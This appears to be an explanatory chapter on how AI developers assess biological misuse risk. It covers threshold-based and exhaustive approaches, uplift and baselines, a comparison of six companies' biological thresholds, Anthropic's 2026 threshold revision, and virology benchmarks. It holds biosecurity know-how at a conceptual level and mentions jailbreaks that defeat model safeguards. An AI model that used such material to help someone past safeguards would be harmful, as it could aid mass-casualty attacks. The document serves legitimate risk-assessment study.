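# Threshold-based and exhaustive assessment of biological misuse risk from AI

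## Two ways to begin an assessment

Companies that build advanced AI models usually check before release whether a model could help someone cause biological harm. In this risk assessment, a team decides which harms matter, gathers evidence on whether the model makes them more likely, and advises the company to release the model, restrict it or add protections. In The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence*, Steph Guerra, who leads work on AI and biology at the US think tank RAND, pointed out that nobody can run the decisive test, because it would mean having someone build a weapon. Assessors therefore have to choose which indirect evidence to collect.

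In this invented example, a team of six specialists has four weeks to assess a new model before its planned release. Working five days a week, they have 120 person-days in total, and every set of questions, expert interview and laboratory exercise uses some of that time. They have to decide what to do first.

In a *threshold-based assessment*, assessors start from a few unacceptable outcomes and ask whether the system has capabilities that would make them markedly more likely. For an outcome such as "a person with little biological training starts an epidemic", they work backwards to identify what that person would have to get right, which of those things a model could help with, and how good the help would have to be. They might list a dozen capabilities and plan to test the five that matter most, deliberately leaving the model's other biological capabilities untested. RAND (2026) starts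 this way in its biosecurity strategy for the AI era, which takes events at least ten times the scale of the COVID-19 pandemic as its worst case and looks for ways to interrupt the routes that lead to them.

In an *exhaustive assessment*, the team starts by listing all the dual-use capabilities and pathways it can find, whatever their severity, and then scores them. If the list has 140 entries and each takes a specialist half a day to describe and score, this work takes up 70 of the 120 days before anyone has asked the model a question. The advantage is that the team has looked at abilities that nobody would have thought to connect with a catastrophe, and can explain why each one ranks where it does.

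Real programmes mix the two. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, describes both in *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) as ways to do threat modelling, which means working out how an attacker might use a system. Analysts can begin with a catastrophe and ask how AI might enable it, or begin with what a model can do and project how someone might misuse it. The Forum says effective threat modelling typically combines them. The biological tests in Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) also combine them. Meta built the tests to inform a judgement on two catastrophic outcomes defined in its safety framework, but many of them measure broad abilities, such as biological knowledge and experimental design. Meta acknowledges that the tests do not cover every capability that could matter in real use.

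The two approaches differ most when a team runs out of time. A team that began from outcomes leaves out the milder harms, while one that began from a list still covers every harm on it but examines each one in less depth.

### Dual use, actors and pathways

*Dual use* describes knowledge or tools that serve legitimate work but could also be used to cause harm. Guerra's example is a model that reasons well about biological systems, which can support research, diagnostics and teaching but could also support harmful design in the wrong hands. The term is too broad, however. Dawn Bloxwich, whose team at Google DeepMind investigates suspicious use of the company's models, told The Irish Times that the information behind a weapon also goes into an antidote or a vaccine. If that is right, most of the biology worth knowing is dual-use, and an assessor who has established only that a capability is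 dual-use knows little about its danger. The assessor also has to know who might misuse it, by what route, and how much the model would add.

The "who" is the *threat actor*. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), which covers the same RAND strategy, describes threat actors ranging from lone individuals to state-backed groups. The same model helps these actors in different ways. According to Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a lone actor mainly gains information and help with troubleshooting, but still lacks laboratory skills. An organised group can pool skills and equipment to act on the information. Insiders at a legitimate laboratory can already get past checks that would stop an outsider. A state programme is already so capable that its relative gain may be small, though a small gain could matter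 more in absolute terms when specialists and advanced facilities are ready to use it.

Even the term "novice" needs a definition before anyone can use it in a test. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) define a biological novice as someone who has completed at least one relevant college-level course but has not finished a degree in the life sciences or gained equivalent experience. This excludes both people with no science background and working biologists.

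An actor also needs intent, not just skill, to be dangerous. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* notes that American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biological and biomedical sciences every year, yet biological attacks remain extremely rare. Few people have had both the intent and the skill to do mass harm. The worry about AI is largely that it will give the skill to people who already have the intent, which is why so much assessment concentrates on actors with little training.

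A *pathway* is a sequence of steps by which a given kind of actor could get from intent to harm. Besides laboratory work, it includes planning, finding money and materials, avoiding detection, and the attack itself. If an assessment leaves out some of these steps, its result applies to only part of the pathway. Jasper Götting of SecureBio, a non-profit that evaluates biological risk, told Transformer that the operational side is less well understood than the laboratory side, on which most evaluations concentrate.

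### Uplift, baselines and thresholds

*Uplift* is how much more a person can achieve with an AI system than without it. The *baseline* is what that person can use without the system, such as the internet as of a stated year. A model that accurately recites a textbook provides no uplift over a baseline that includes the textbook, unless it saves the reader time or prevents misunderstandings. Gupta and colleagues write that before measuring uplift, a team must define the population of actors, the tools they have without the model, the part of the attack under study, the scoring method, and the rule for when a difference is large enough to count.

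The choice of baseline alone can change the verdict. Suppose a novice with the internet of 2023 scores 20 out of 100 on a planning task, and three successive models raise the score to 30, 40 and 50. Each model adds ten points to what was available just before its release, and a developer could truthfully call each one a modest step. Compared with 2023, the third model adds thirty. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) gives this as the reason to fix a baseline year, since a baseline that moves with the technology can hide a dangerous rise in absolute ability. But a fixed baseline becomes outdated. If the second model is already available to everyone, withholding the third takes only ten points away from an attacker, and the measured thirty overstates what the developer's decision can achieve. The Forum treats the right baseline as an open question. A careful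 assessment would report both the total rise since the fixed year and the amount this release would add.

A *capability threshold* is a level of ability, fixed in advance, at which a developer must assess further or add safeguards. Most company thresholds in biology are of this kind and concern significant help to people with limited expertise. A *risk threshold* is a numerical level of probability and severity of harm above which risk is unacceptable. It is closer to what people care about but much harder to measure, because someone has to estimate the probability of harm.

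*Safeguards* are measures that prevent misuse of a model; the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) uses the word interchangeably with "mitigation measures". Common safeguards include filters that block harmful questions or answers, and programmes that open advanced functions only to users the developer has vetted. If a model reaches a given threshold, the safeguards tied to that threshold apply. The threshold should be written down early because a company with a finished product and a release date has reasons to raise it.

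### Language models and biological AI tools

"AI" in this field covers two kinds of system, which Sandbrink (2023) distinguished early on. General language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, learn mainly from text. They spread and organise knowledge by gathering scattered facts, explaining them at the reader's level and helping when something goes wrong. Sandbrink expected them mainly to lower the barriers to misuse. *Biological AI tools* are specialised models trained on biological data, such as sequences or structures. They help to predict or design biological properties and, according to Sandbrink, extend what already sophisticated actors can do.

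The Transformer reporter's experience illustrates the difference in who benefits. The reporter, who has a doctorate in neuroscience, looked up a half-remembered protein in the public database of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's tool for predicting protein structures, and understood little of the identifiers and confidence scores it returned. A chatbot could have explained the terms, but knowing what to do with them would have taken expertise that even training in a neighbouring field does not provide.

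Biological tools and general-purpose models call for different starting points. Hanke, Rath and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* that developers build many biological tools for one purpose, which they know before training starts, while worrying abilities in general-purpose models emerge without anyone intending them. Listing the capabilities of a single-purpose tool may therefore take only an afternoon. For a general model, the list has no natural end, and working back from an outcome is often the only way to keep the assessment finite. Large biological foundation models fall between these cases because users can adapt them to many tasks. The literature has also tended to treat biological tools and general models separately. For example, the National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) studied biological tools and left general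 chatbots out of its scope.

Assessing language models and biological tools separately is getting harder to defend, because AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by operating other software, can now run specialised tools and report the results in plain words. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), evaluations still generally examine one tool at a time, so it is unclear whether they overstate or understate the risk from several systems working together. A team could clear a language model because its answers are too vague, clear a biological tool because it is too hard to use, and miss the risk from the two combined.

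### Where information runs out

Some steps in a pathway are hard because the actor lacks knowledge, and others because the actor lacks equipment, materials or manual skill. A language model can easily give an explanation to a million people, but it cannot supply them with laboratories or controlled materials. *Tacit knowledge* lies between information and equipment. It is the practical skill that people normally pick up by working beside someone who already has it, such as noticing that a procedure has started to go wrong and knowing what to change.

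This matters because a pathway is only as easy as its hardest step. The *bottleneck* is the step at which most attempts would fail, and which therefore limits the chance of success overall. Take a pathway with four unnamed steps and 1,000 people who each try once. At the first step 800 succeed; half of those get through the second, leaving 400; only 2 per cent of these, or 8, survive the third; half of those finish, so 4 succeed. Now give everyone a model that makes the first step effortless. All 1,000 pass it, and in the end 5 succeed instead of 4. A model that raised the odds at the third step from 2 to 10 per cent, and did nothing else, would raise the final number from 4 to 20. The first model might look far more impressive in a demonstration. (The sum assumes that people don't retry and that the odds at each step stay put, and a determined group would violate both assumptions.)

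An assessor can conclude little from a finding that a model "knows a lot about biology" without knowing where the bottleneck lies and whether information would ease it. The Frontier Model Forum warns that information alone may not get an actor past the need for facilities and materials. Chan and colleagues want evaluations to measure five things separately: getting information, planning experiments, troubleshooting, physical execution and recovery from failure. A single combined score would hide which of these a model helps with.

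Researchers disagree about how much the need for hands-on skill, or tacit knowledge, protects against misuse. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, think that safety assessments rely on it too heavily and may create false security. Their evidence includes a Norwegian ultranationalist who successfully carried out complex chemical syntheses, and past efforts to write down the laboratory steps for producing viruses. The chemical case is an imperfect comparison for biology, because living material can fail in ways that a chemical reaction does not. Still, it weakens any assessment that assumes tacit knowledge is a barrier without checking how hard that barrier is to overcome.

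### Two kinds of error

An assessment can miss a dangerous pathway, or it can lead a developer to restrict useful biology for little gain in safety.

The first error often begins when a risk model leaves out a pathway. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review that scores companies' safety policies, faults one company because its published risk model for biological and chemical weapons followed a single pathway and gave no justification for believing that all the relevant ones had been considered. Good tests along that pathway would provide no information about the others.

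The second error harms legitimate users. *BioTIER* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for when models should refuse biological questions, contrasts developers who refuse broad categories of biology as a precaution with developers who allow more and may let through material highly relevant to misuse. In one example of broad restriction, The Irish Times reported in September 2026 that most biology and chemistry requests to Anthropic's leading model, Fable, are redirected to the older Opus 4.8, as the safer model for those subjects. Students and vaccine researchers therefore get the weaker model too.

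Hanke and colleagues face both errors when they design a rule for which biological tools should undergo a review before development. They want the rule to catch every tool that would pose a substantial risk and leave the harmless majority alone. An invented example shows why this is hard. Suppose ten of 1,000 tools are dangerous. A narrow rule sends 30 tools to review, including eight of the dangerous ones. A broad rule sends 300, including all ten. The broad rule catches two more dangerous tools but delays 268 more harmless ones. Many people would accept the extra delays if either of those two tools could contribute to a pandemic, but few would if the worst they could cause were a small local incident.

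The argument for beginning from outcomes is that the most severe harms should be assessed first. In *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues (2025) argue that evaluating a model for every possible accident or misdeed would be a significant challenge, and that effort should go first to pandemic-scale harms. They acknowledge that this departs from traditional biosafety practice, which focuses more on common, smaller accidents.

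Either approach can lead a developer to miss a danger or restrict harmless work. Starting from a few outcomes risks missing what nobody named, and a threshold set too low restricts harmless work. A developer with a long list may be tempted to restrict everything on it, and a team that spreads 120 days over 140 entries can list the dangerous pathway but score it wrongly after half a day's work. A ranked catalogue of ways to cause harm is also an *information hazard*, a risk that arises from spreading true information, so the team may have to withhold its most thorough work from outsiders who could have pointed out what was missing.

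## Working back from unacceptable outcomes to a threshold

A threshold-based assessment needs a rule, written before testing starts, that commits the developer to a certain response if a model can do a certain thing. A team first chooses an outcome and decides how severe it has to be. It then describes who could cause the outcome and by what general route, and names the capability that would make it markedly easier for them. Finally, it writes the threshold and attaches a response. Good testing can't make up for a poor choice in these steps, because the testers will look only for what is in the rule.

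Developers publish these rules in policies the industry calls frontier AI frameworks. In its June 2025 report on risk taxonomy and thresholds, the Frontier Model Forum dates the earliest to late 2023, when Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework. By mid-2025, more than a dozen other developers had published their own.

### From an outcome to a rule

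This procedure leaves out most harms that AI might cause. The Frontier Model Forum considers it most useful for risks with four features: the model adds danger beyond that of existing tools, the harm would be severe and widespread, there is a credible (though not necessarily likely) route to it, and it could happen too fast or be too permanent for anyone to correct. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reported that OpenAI applies a similar filter, under which a capability must meet all five criteria. One criterion is that the danger be measurable. This makes the rule usable, but a capability nobody yet knows how to measure gets no threshold, however bad the outcome would be.

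Severity cut-offs vary widely. The UK's National Risk Register, which the Forum cites as a model, classes an event as catastrophic if it kills more than 1,000 people or causes tens of billions of pounds of damage. The definition used by FEMA, the US emergency agency, gives no figure. Two US state laws start much lower than the UK, at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of company thresholds. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a much higher threshold for novel weapons, which covers those that could cause events at least as bad as COVID-19, meaning millions of deaths. The cut-off largely determines what the team will study. A poison or a non-contagious agent could meet a cut-off of 1,000 deaths, but if the cut-off is in the millions, the team will look almost entirely at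 contagious disease.

To describe the actor and the route, developers consult experts, commission forecasts, study comparable technologies and run tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through an attack as it unfolds. A team might start with "a biological attack" and narrow it to people of moderate skill making a known agent, or highly skilled people making a new one. Time and money are some of the most useful details to specify. According to the Frontier Model Forum, Anthropic's policy in force in May 2025 assumed an attacker with funding, up to a year to work and no specialised expertise at the start. Testers can use that description more easily than "a malicious novice", which doesn't specify how long the attacker would keep trying.

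The team then asks where such a person would fail and whether a model could help them succeed. In its paper on biosafety thresholds, the Frontier Model Forum groups the relevant abilities into expert-level scientific reasoning, help with acquiring materials and equipment, help with design and troubleshooting, help with deployment, and autonomous biological research. It advises developers to test these abilities at the known bottlenecks and to consider the results together, since one strong result is rarely conclusive.

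The invented team of six specialists from the previous section might choose an outbreak that kills more than 10,000 people, and an actor consisting of three people with undergraduate science degrees, modest funds and a year. Their advisers believe that such a group would nearly always fail at the third of four steps, because it would not recognise what had gone wrong. The team should therefore define the capability as diagnosing failures at that step well enough for the group to recover. "Knows biology" would be far too wide a definition, and "scores 80 per cent on our question set" would be too narrow, because a model could pass the test without helping at that step, or help without passing. A usable threshold might be that the model raises this group's success rate at step three from 2 per cent with the internet of 2023 to at least 10 per cent.

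No company writes its threshold that precisely, which is understandable because the 2 per cent is a guess that the team would have to defend.

### Attaching the response

The Frontier Model Forum describes a response in two stages. A model that reaches an *enabling capability threshold* could contribute to extreme harm if released without further safeguards, so the developer assesses it more closely. The developer then uses an *acceptable deployment threshold* to decide whether the model with its safeguards in place is safe enough to release or train further. This if-then form gives developers a fixed trigger for putting safeguards in place without making them pay for those safeguards years before they are needed.

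The response should fit the actor and the route. In May 2025 Anthropic stopped requiring its security standard to prevent model theft by sophisticated insiders. It reasoned in the policy's changelog that the danger from attackers with basic skills comes from many people gaining access to an unguarded model. That is more likely to happen through a *jailbreak*, a way of prompting a model that defeats its safeguards, than through theft by one of a few employees. This conclusion is disputable, because a single thief could publish a stolen model for everyone. But critics can see which assumption to challenge, which they can't do when a company only lists its security measures.

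Anthropic has since stopped attaching fixed lists of safeguards to future thresholds because it found them too rigid. It now specifies what a developer should be able to argue. For help with known weapons, the developer should be able to argue strongly that individuals and fairly small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm, whether by using the model or by stealing it. Anthropic acknowledges the drawback that developers may have very different ideas of what counts as a good argument. It also separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends to the whole industry, and says it can't commit to following the recommendations unilaterally. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the research organisation GovAI judged it better on balance to be honest about such constraints than to keep commitments that a company would not follow in practice. GovAI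 also worried that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

Other developers had already made their responses depend on competitors, so setting a threshold in advance doesn't guarantee how a developer will respond when a model reaches it. In mid-2025 OpenAI allowed itself to adjust its safeguards if a rival released a comparable model without similar protection, according to the Frontier Model Forum. To do so, it had to rigorously confirm that the overall risk of severe harm would not meaningfully rise, publicly acknowledge the change and remain more protective than the rival. Google DeepMind said that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

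### Meta's outcome-led framework

Meta works back from outcomes to thresholds more literally than most developers. According to the Frontier Model Forum, Meta defines catastrophic outcomes, writes threat scenarios that would lead to them, and then looks for the capabilities that are "essential to enabling the realization" of a scenario. One example is proficiency in biology at the level of someone with a doctorate. A hospital or a drug company would also want this proficiency from a model, but finding it only starts the inquiry. Meta then rates the model as a Moderate, High or Critical risk according to how far it could enable the scenario in the form Meta plans to release: closed, limited, or with its *weights* (the numbers that make up the trained model) open for anyone to download.

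The same model can therefore get two ratings, depending on how Meta releases it. Filters may keep the scenario out of reach while the model stays on Meta's own servers, but users can remove them if Meta publishes the weights. A threshold based on capability alone would produce the same rating in both cases, which is a serious weakness for a company that often publishes weights.

Meta's approach counts only "net new" outcomes, meaning outcomes that people couldn't already achieve with existing tools, including other companies' frontier models. If two developers reach the same dangerous capability in the same month, whichever releases second can truthfully say that its model makes nothing newly possible. Any moving baseline has this weakness, and the Forum calls the resulting gradual build-up of risk "risk creep". Microsoft and Amazon share this weakness because they also compare their models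 with what is already available.

### Why pandemics first

Pannu and colleagues argue that the procedure should start with the worst outcome, which for them is a pandemic in people or a similar event among animals, plants or the wider environment. Their first premise is that nobody can test for everything.

The next premise is that harm can grow much further when an agent is transmissible. Toxins and agents that don't spread from person to person can hurt large groups of people, but the damage is self-limited. A transmissible agent can keep spreading until it overwhelms health systems, and the measures needed to contain it also do harm. If this is right, preventing such an agent from being made is worth much more than responding once it is spreading, and it makes sense to put testing effort there.

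Pannu and colleagues are also concerned about hindering science. Restricting scientific information is practically and legally difficult, especially in biology, so they want restrictions to be few and well targeted. A developer that tests for a handful of pandemic-related capabilities can leave the rest of biology unrestricted.

To get from "pandemic" to something a tester can measure, Pannu and colleagues would test for general capabilities, whatever the organism. They reject two familiar alternatives. Lists of named pathogens are easy to follow, but they adapt poorly to new technology and can create a false sense of security. Detailed attack scenarios are no better because, as a National Academies panel concluded in 2006, it is futile to predict exactly how terrorists or hostile states will misuse biology. This position seems to conflict with that of Meta, which builds its thresholds on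 scenarios, but in practice testers probably need both approaches. A scenario that is too specific will miss the attack someone actually attempts, but a team can't decide how much of a capability is too much without some idea of the actor and the route.

Pannu and colleagues concede the obvious objection that ordinary biosafety puts common, smaller accidents first. Suppose, using invented figures, that small accidents kill 500 people a year in total and a pandemic would kill 10 million. The pandemic accounts for more expected deaths only if its annual chance is above 1 in 20,000. Nobody knows that chance well enough to be sure whether it is above 1 in 20,000.

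For an AI developer, though, the totals matter less than how much the model changes them. If a model raised the yearly chance of that pandemic by 1 in 100,000, it would add 100 expected deaths a year. If it made small accidents 10 per cent more common, it would add 50. The comparison still depends on guesses about the model's effects, but testing the model can improve them. Laboratories also have trained staff, inspections and incident reports to deal with small accidents, and they can learn from one accident before the next. Nobody can learn to handle pandemics through such frequent experience, which is a reason to spend scarce evaluation time on the most severe harms.

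The objection is stronger for medium-sized harms. An attack with a non-contagious agent that killed several hundred people would be a historic crime, and a team that put pandemics first might run out of time before testing whether a model could help with one. Pannu and colleagues want the other capabilities assessed too, but later. They also expect dangerous capabilities to advance together to some degree, so that tests for the most dangerous ones would give some warning of the others, but they say this needs more research.

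### Four kinds of threshold

Once a team has identified an unacceptable outcome, it can set the threshold in any of four places. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) compares them.

A *compute threshold* is a limit on the computing power that a developer uses to train a model. Developers can calculate that computing power before training begins, and models trained with more of it have so far tended to be more capable. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report models trained mainly on biological sequence data with more than 10<sup>23</sup> operations. But better algorithms let developers get the same ability from less computing power, so a small model can be dangerous while a large one is harmless. The Forum recommends compute thresholds only as a first filter.

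A *risk threshold*, at the other end, directly limits the probability and severity of harm. Aviation regulators can set a maximum chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour because they have long records and an understanding of how aircraft fail. AI developers have neither for biological attacks. Somebody also has to decide how much risk is acceptable, and the Forum thinks developers shouldn't do so alone.

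Capability thresholds, the most common kind, are easier to test than risk thresholds and a better guide to danger than computing power. But they leave out who will have access to the model, with what safeguards, and what else stands in an attacker's way. An *outcome-based threshold*, such as Meta's, takes this context into account because it depends on whether the model would enable a defined threat scenario. The drawback is that someone has to write realistic scenarios that cover a wide enough range of threats, and then test the model against them.

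The four types of threshold can give different results for the same model. Suppose a developer trains a model with half the computing power that its compute threshold allows. The model can troubleshoot the hard step of a pathway well enough to cross a capability threshold. The developer plans to give only 200 vetted laboratories access, and the team concludes that the threat scenario remains out of reach, so the model stays below the outcome-based threshold. Experts then put the yearly chance that the model leads to a mass-casualty event somewhere between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 100. The risk threshold of 1 in 10,000 falls within that range, so nobody can say whether the model exceeds it.

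### What "non-expert uplift" leaves open

By May 2025, the six developers whose policies the Frontier Model Forum compared had settled on roughly the same biological threshold, which the Forum calls an emerging consensus. A model crosses the threshold when it significantly enables people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy biological threats, compared with other available resources. Interpreting almost any term in this definition differently can change which models cross the threshold.

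AI developers describe the actor in their thresholds differently. OpenAI's "novice" has a basic relevant technical background. Anthropic's example is someone with an undergraduate degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. Google DeepMind refers to "low to medium resourced actors", which describes resources rather than skill. Anterola and colleagues read this as implying a similar level of expertise, but a poorly resourced actor could have a doctorate in biology, and the description excludes a wealthy amateur.

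The labels that companies give their levels don't make those levels easier to compare. Microsoft's Critical level covers help with a known threat for a low-skilled actor, and its High level covers such help for a medium-skilled actor, such as someone with a science education. OpenAI's High level covers help with a known threat for a novice. Whether the companies agree depends on whether OpenAI's "novice" means Microsoft's low-skilled or medium-skilled actor. OpenAI's own labels have also changed. The earlier framework that Pannu and colleagues quote placed help that enabled "anyone" to create a known threat at Critical, but the 2025 version places the nearest equivalent at High.

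OpenAI compares its models with a baseline of the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Anthropic's 2025 wording used the online resources of 2023, while Amazon uses publicly available research and tools, which improve every year. A fixed baseline and a moving one can lead to opposite conclusions about the same model, as the previous section showed.

Companies describe the degree of help that would cross a threshold as "significant", "meaningful" or "material", and the Frontier Model Forum accepts that developers have to use their judgement about what these words mean. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticises OpenAI's High threshold because it could refer to enabling 0.01 per cent of novices or all of them. Among a million novices, that is the difference between 100 people and a million. Developers also have to choose between measuring relative and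 absolute gains. A model that raises a novice's chance of success from 1 in 100,000 to 5 in 100,000 multiplies it by five but adds only four successes per 100,000 attempts. One that raises it from 20 to 25 per cent multiplies it by only 1.25 but adds 5,000 successes per 100,000 attempts.

Pannu and colleagues report that Anthropic's early documents suggested a threshold of a 25 per cent increase in accuracy on advanced weapons-related questions, compared with using Google alone. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced tests specified in advance with a requirement to argue that a model was far enough from the threshold, on the grounds that fixed tests might miss new risks or be too cautious. Both concerns are valid, but outsiders can check a score more easily than an argument.

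The companies mostly worry about known agents when the user has little training, and about new ones when the user is an expert. A model can help with a known agent by explaining and troubleshooting existing work, but to help with a new one it has to contribute something original.

Amazon's threshold requires that a non-expert could "reliably" produce and deploy a weapon, and one of Meta's requires that small groups could "consistently" carry out complex laboratory work. Reliability is a doubtful test for catastrophic risk, because a method that usually fails is still likely to succeed at least once over enough attempts. If each attempt has a 10 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts is about 65 per cent.

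Anthropic's 2025 threshold covered help with obtaining, producing *or* deploying a weapon, while its 2026 threshold covers help to "create/obtain *and* deploy" one. On a strict reading, a model that helped only with production would have met the 2025 threshold but would not meet the 2026 one.

### The wording at six companies

The table compares the thresholds term by term. The Anthropic rows follow version 3.4 of its policy, in effect since July 8, 2026. Google DeepMind's row follows version 3.0 of its framework, which Anterola and colleagues treated as current in July 2026. OpenAI's rows follow version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), whose High and Critical levels OpenAI was still using in August 2026, in a case about cyberattacks. The wording for Microsoft, Amazon and Meta is what the Frontier Model Forum recorded in May 2025, and the companies may have revised it since.

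| Company and level | Who gets help | Compared with | How much help | With what |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known weapons (July 2026) | People with basic technical backgrounds | Not stated in the threshold | "Significantly help" | Creating or obtaining, and deploying, chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophe |
| Anthropic, novel weapons (July 2026) | A well-resourced team | The best AI models of 2023 | Substitutes for one of a small number of world-leading specialists | Novel weapons with consequences like those of COVID-19 or worse |
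| OpenAI, High (April 2025) | Novices with a basic relevant background | Tools available in 2021 | "Meaningful counterfactual assistance" | Creating known biological or chemical threats |
| OpenAI, Critical (April 2025) | An expert, or nobody if the model works alone | Not stated | Enables the expert, or completes the whole cycle unaided | A highly dangerous novel threat; working alone, a regulated or novel one |
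| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | Low to medium resourced actors | Not stated in the threshold | "Uplift in reference scenarios" | Additional expected harm "at severe scale" |
| Microsoft, High (as of May 2025) | An expert, or a medium-skilled actor | Currently available tools and information | "Meaningful uplift" | A novel threat for the expert, a known one for the medium-skilled actor |
| Microsoft, Critical (as of May 2025) | An expert, or a low-skilled actor | Currently available tools and information | "Meaningful uplift" for the expert; significantly lower barriers for the low-skilled actor | A highly dangerous novel threat for the expert, a known one for the low-skilled actor |
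| Amazon (as of May 2025) | People who are not subject experts | Other publicly available research or tools | "Material uplift", enough to succeed reliably | Producing and deploying a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon |
| Meta (as of May 2025) | Small groups of low or moderate skill | Existing tools, including other frontier models | Enough to succeed, in one case consistently | Complex chemical and biological work |

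Few of these thresholds follow the advice to put pandemics first. OpenAI's High level covers known biological and chemical threats with no minimum size, and only Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons refers to a pandemic. All of the thresholds concern people who mean harm, so they exclude a case that Pannu and colleagues include, in which a well-meaning researcher accidentally causes an outbreak with a model's help.

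Google DeepMind has changed the kind of threshold it uses. The earlier version covered significant help with dual-use scientific protocols that substantially increased someone's ability to cause mass casualties. The current version refers to expected harm, which brings it closer to a risk threshold, though it doesn't give a number.

Anterola and colleagues find that the lower thresholds at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind mean much the same thing, but they caution that the agreement is only in the text. The upper thresholds are harder to match up because Google DeepMind has none and OpenAI hasn't shown in published evaluations how it would test for its own.

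### When a threshold is read literally

Anthropic discovered the problem with its own upper threshold in April 2026. A model then crossed that threshold if it could "significantly help" threat actors, such as expert-backed teams with moderate resources, create or obtain and deploy weapons with the potential for damage far beyond that of COVID-19. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.7, which reports the model's safety tests, Anthropic wrote that, taken at face value, this wording applied to Opus 4.7 and "many models already". Anterola and colleagues, who quote the card, report that Anthropic called this a very literal reading that did not match the risks its policy was meant to address. Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed the threshold and said that it would probably revise the wording. It also found the lower threshold too vague to judge with confidence.

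An expert team gets significant help from a search engine, a good textbook or software that cleans its data. Because the threshold contained no baseline, it had no way to exclude this ordinary help, and "significantly" had no scale. The severity clause, though it looked demanding, described only the weapon and set no minimum for the model's contribution.

Under the revision Anthropic issued on May 26, 2026, a model now meets the threshold only if it can substitute for scarce human expertise, so that a well-resourced team could do from start to finish what would otherwise require recruiting one of a small number of world-leading specialists. Anthropic explains in footnotes that the small number might be hundreds, that the team might have millions of dollars and recent graduates of top doctoral programmes, and that "otherwise" means a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

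Critics objected both to the change and to how Anthropic described it. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* points out that the next model's card called the new wording a clarification, when it was a revision that raised the threshold. *Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card*, a commentary on the same document, calls the new threshold strictly harder to cross and disputes the assumption behind it, that a shortage of top specialists is the main barrier to novel weapons. If the main barrier is something else, a model could remove it without crossing the threshold.

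The critics are right that the required capability went up, and Anthropic's policy does call the change a revision. But "strictly harder" isn't quite accurate, because the severity cut-off came down from damage far beyond COVID-19 to damage comparable with it or worse. The new text is also better drafted, since it specifies a baseline, describes a team and sets a standard for how much help counts. However, Anthropic fixed these defects after finding that its models met the old wording, which is what writing thresholds in advance is supposed to prevent. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company in this position is correcting a badly written rule or changing a threshold because it has reached it.

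Developers could make the two easier to tell apart by publishing, with each threshold, examples of help that would and wouldn't count, and the reasons. If Anthropic had done this for its earlier wording, readers could have checked whether the new version excluded anything the old one was meant to cover. Short summaries can also leave out part of a threshold. In September 2026 Anthropic described its lower threshold as meaningful help for someone with a basic technical background to synthesise a known weapon. That omits deployment, which is in the policy's text, so a tester working from the summary would design a different test from one working from the policy.

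## Testing whether a model has crossed the threshold

Nobody can decisively test whether a model has crossed a biological threshold. Even making a weapon's components to prove that a model had helped would probably break the Biological Weapons Convention, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. Testers therefore have to assess parts of the pathway to harm separately. A model brings a novice closer to causing harm only if it has the right knowledge, the novice can extract that knowledge and use it in a laboratory, and the rest of the pathway, from buying materials to the attack itself, also succeeds. Cheap tests cover only the model's knowledge. Some expensive tests also cover laboratory work, but none covers the whole pathway.

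### Question benchmarks

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of questions or tasks that testers can give to any model and usually mark by computer. A good one takes a long time to write but little effort to rerun on the next model, which suits developers who release a new version every few weeks.

SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test is one of the most widely used biology tests for AI models. It has 322 questions about what has gone wrong in an experiment and how to fix it. Hindustan Times reports that three dozen leading experts, each answering part of the test, averaged 22 per cent. The newest models of spring 2026 scored between 55 and 61 per cent without human help, about the same as teams of the best virologists.

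The experts' low score is due in large part to the marking. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) describes a format in which each question has four to ten statements and the test-taker must pick out all the correct ones. If a question has five statements and an expert judges each correctly 74 per cent of the time, the expert will get all five right on only 22 per cent of questions (0.74⁵). A model that judges each statement correctly 89 per cent of the time will score 56 per cent. The gap in overall scores is much wider than the gap in individual judgements, and neither score measures the chance that a given piece of advice is right.

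The models' results are still hard to dismiss, because troubleshooting draws on tacit knowledge and a model that beats experts at it is doing more than repeating textbook facts. But the score doesn't prove that a novice would benefit. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, point out that experts write the questions in such tests, in technical language. A novice may not know what to ask, or notice when the answer is wrong.

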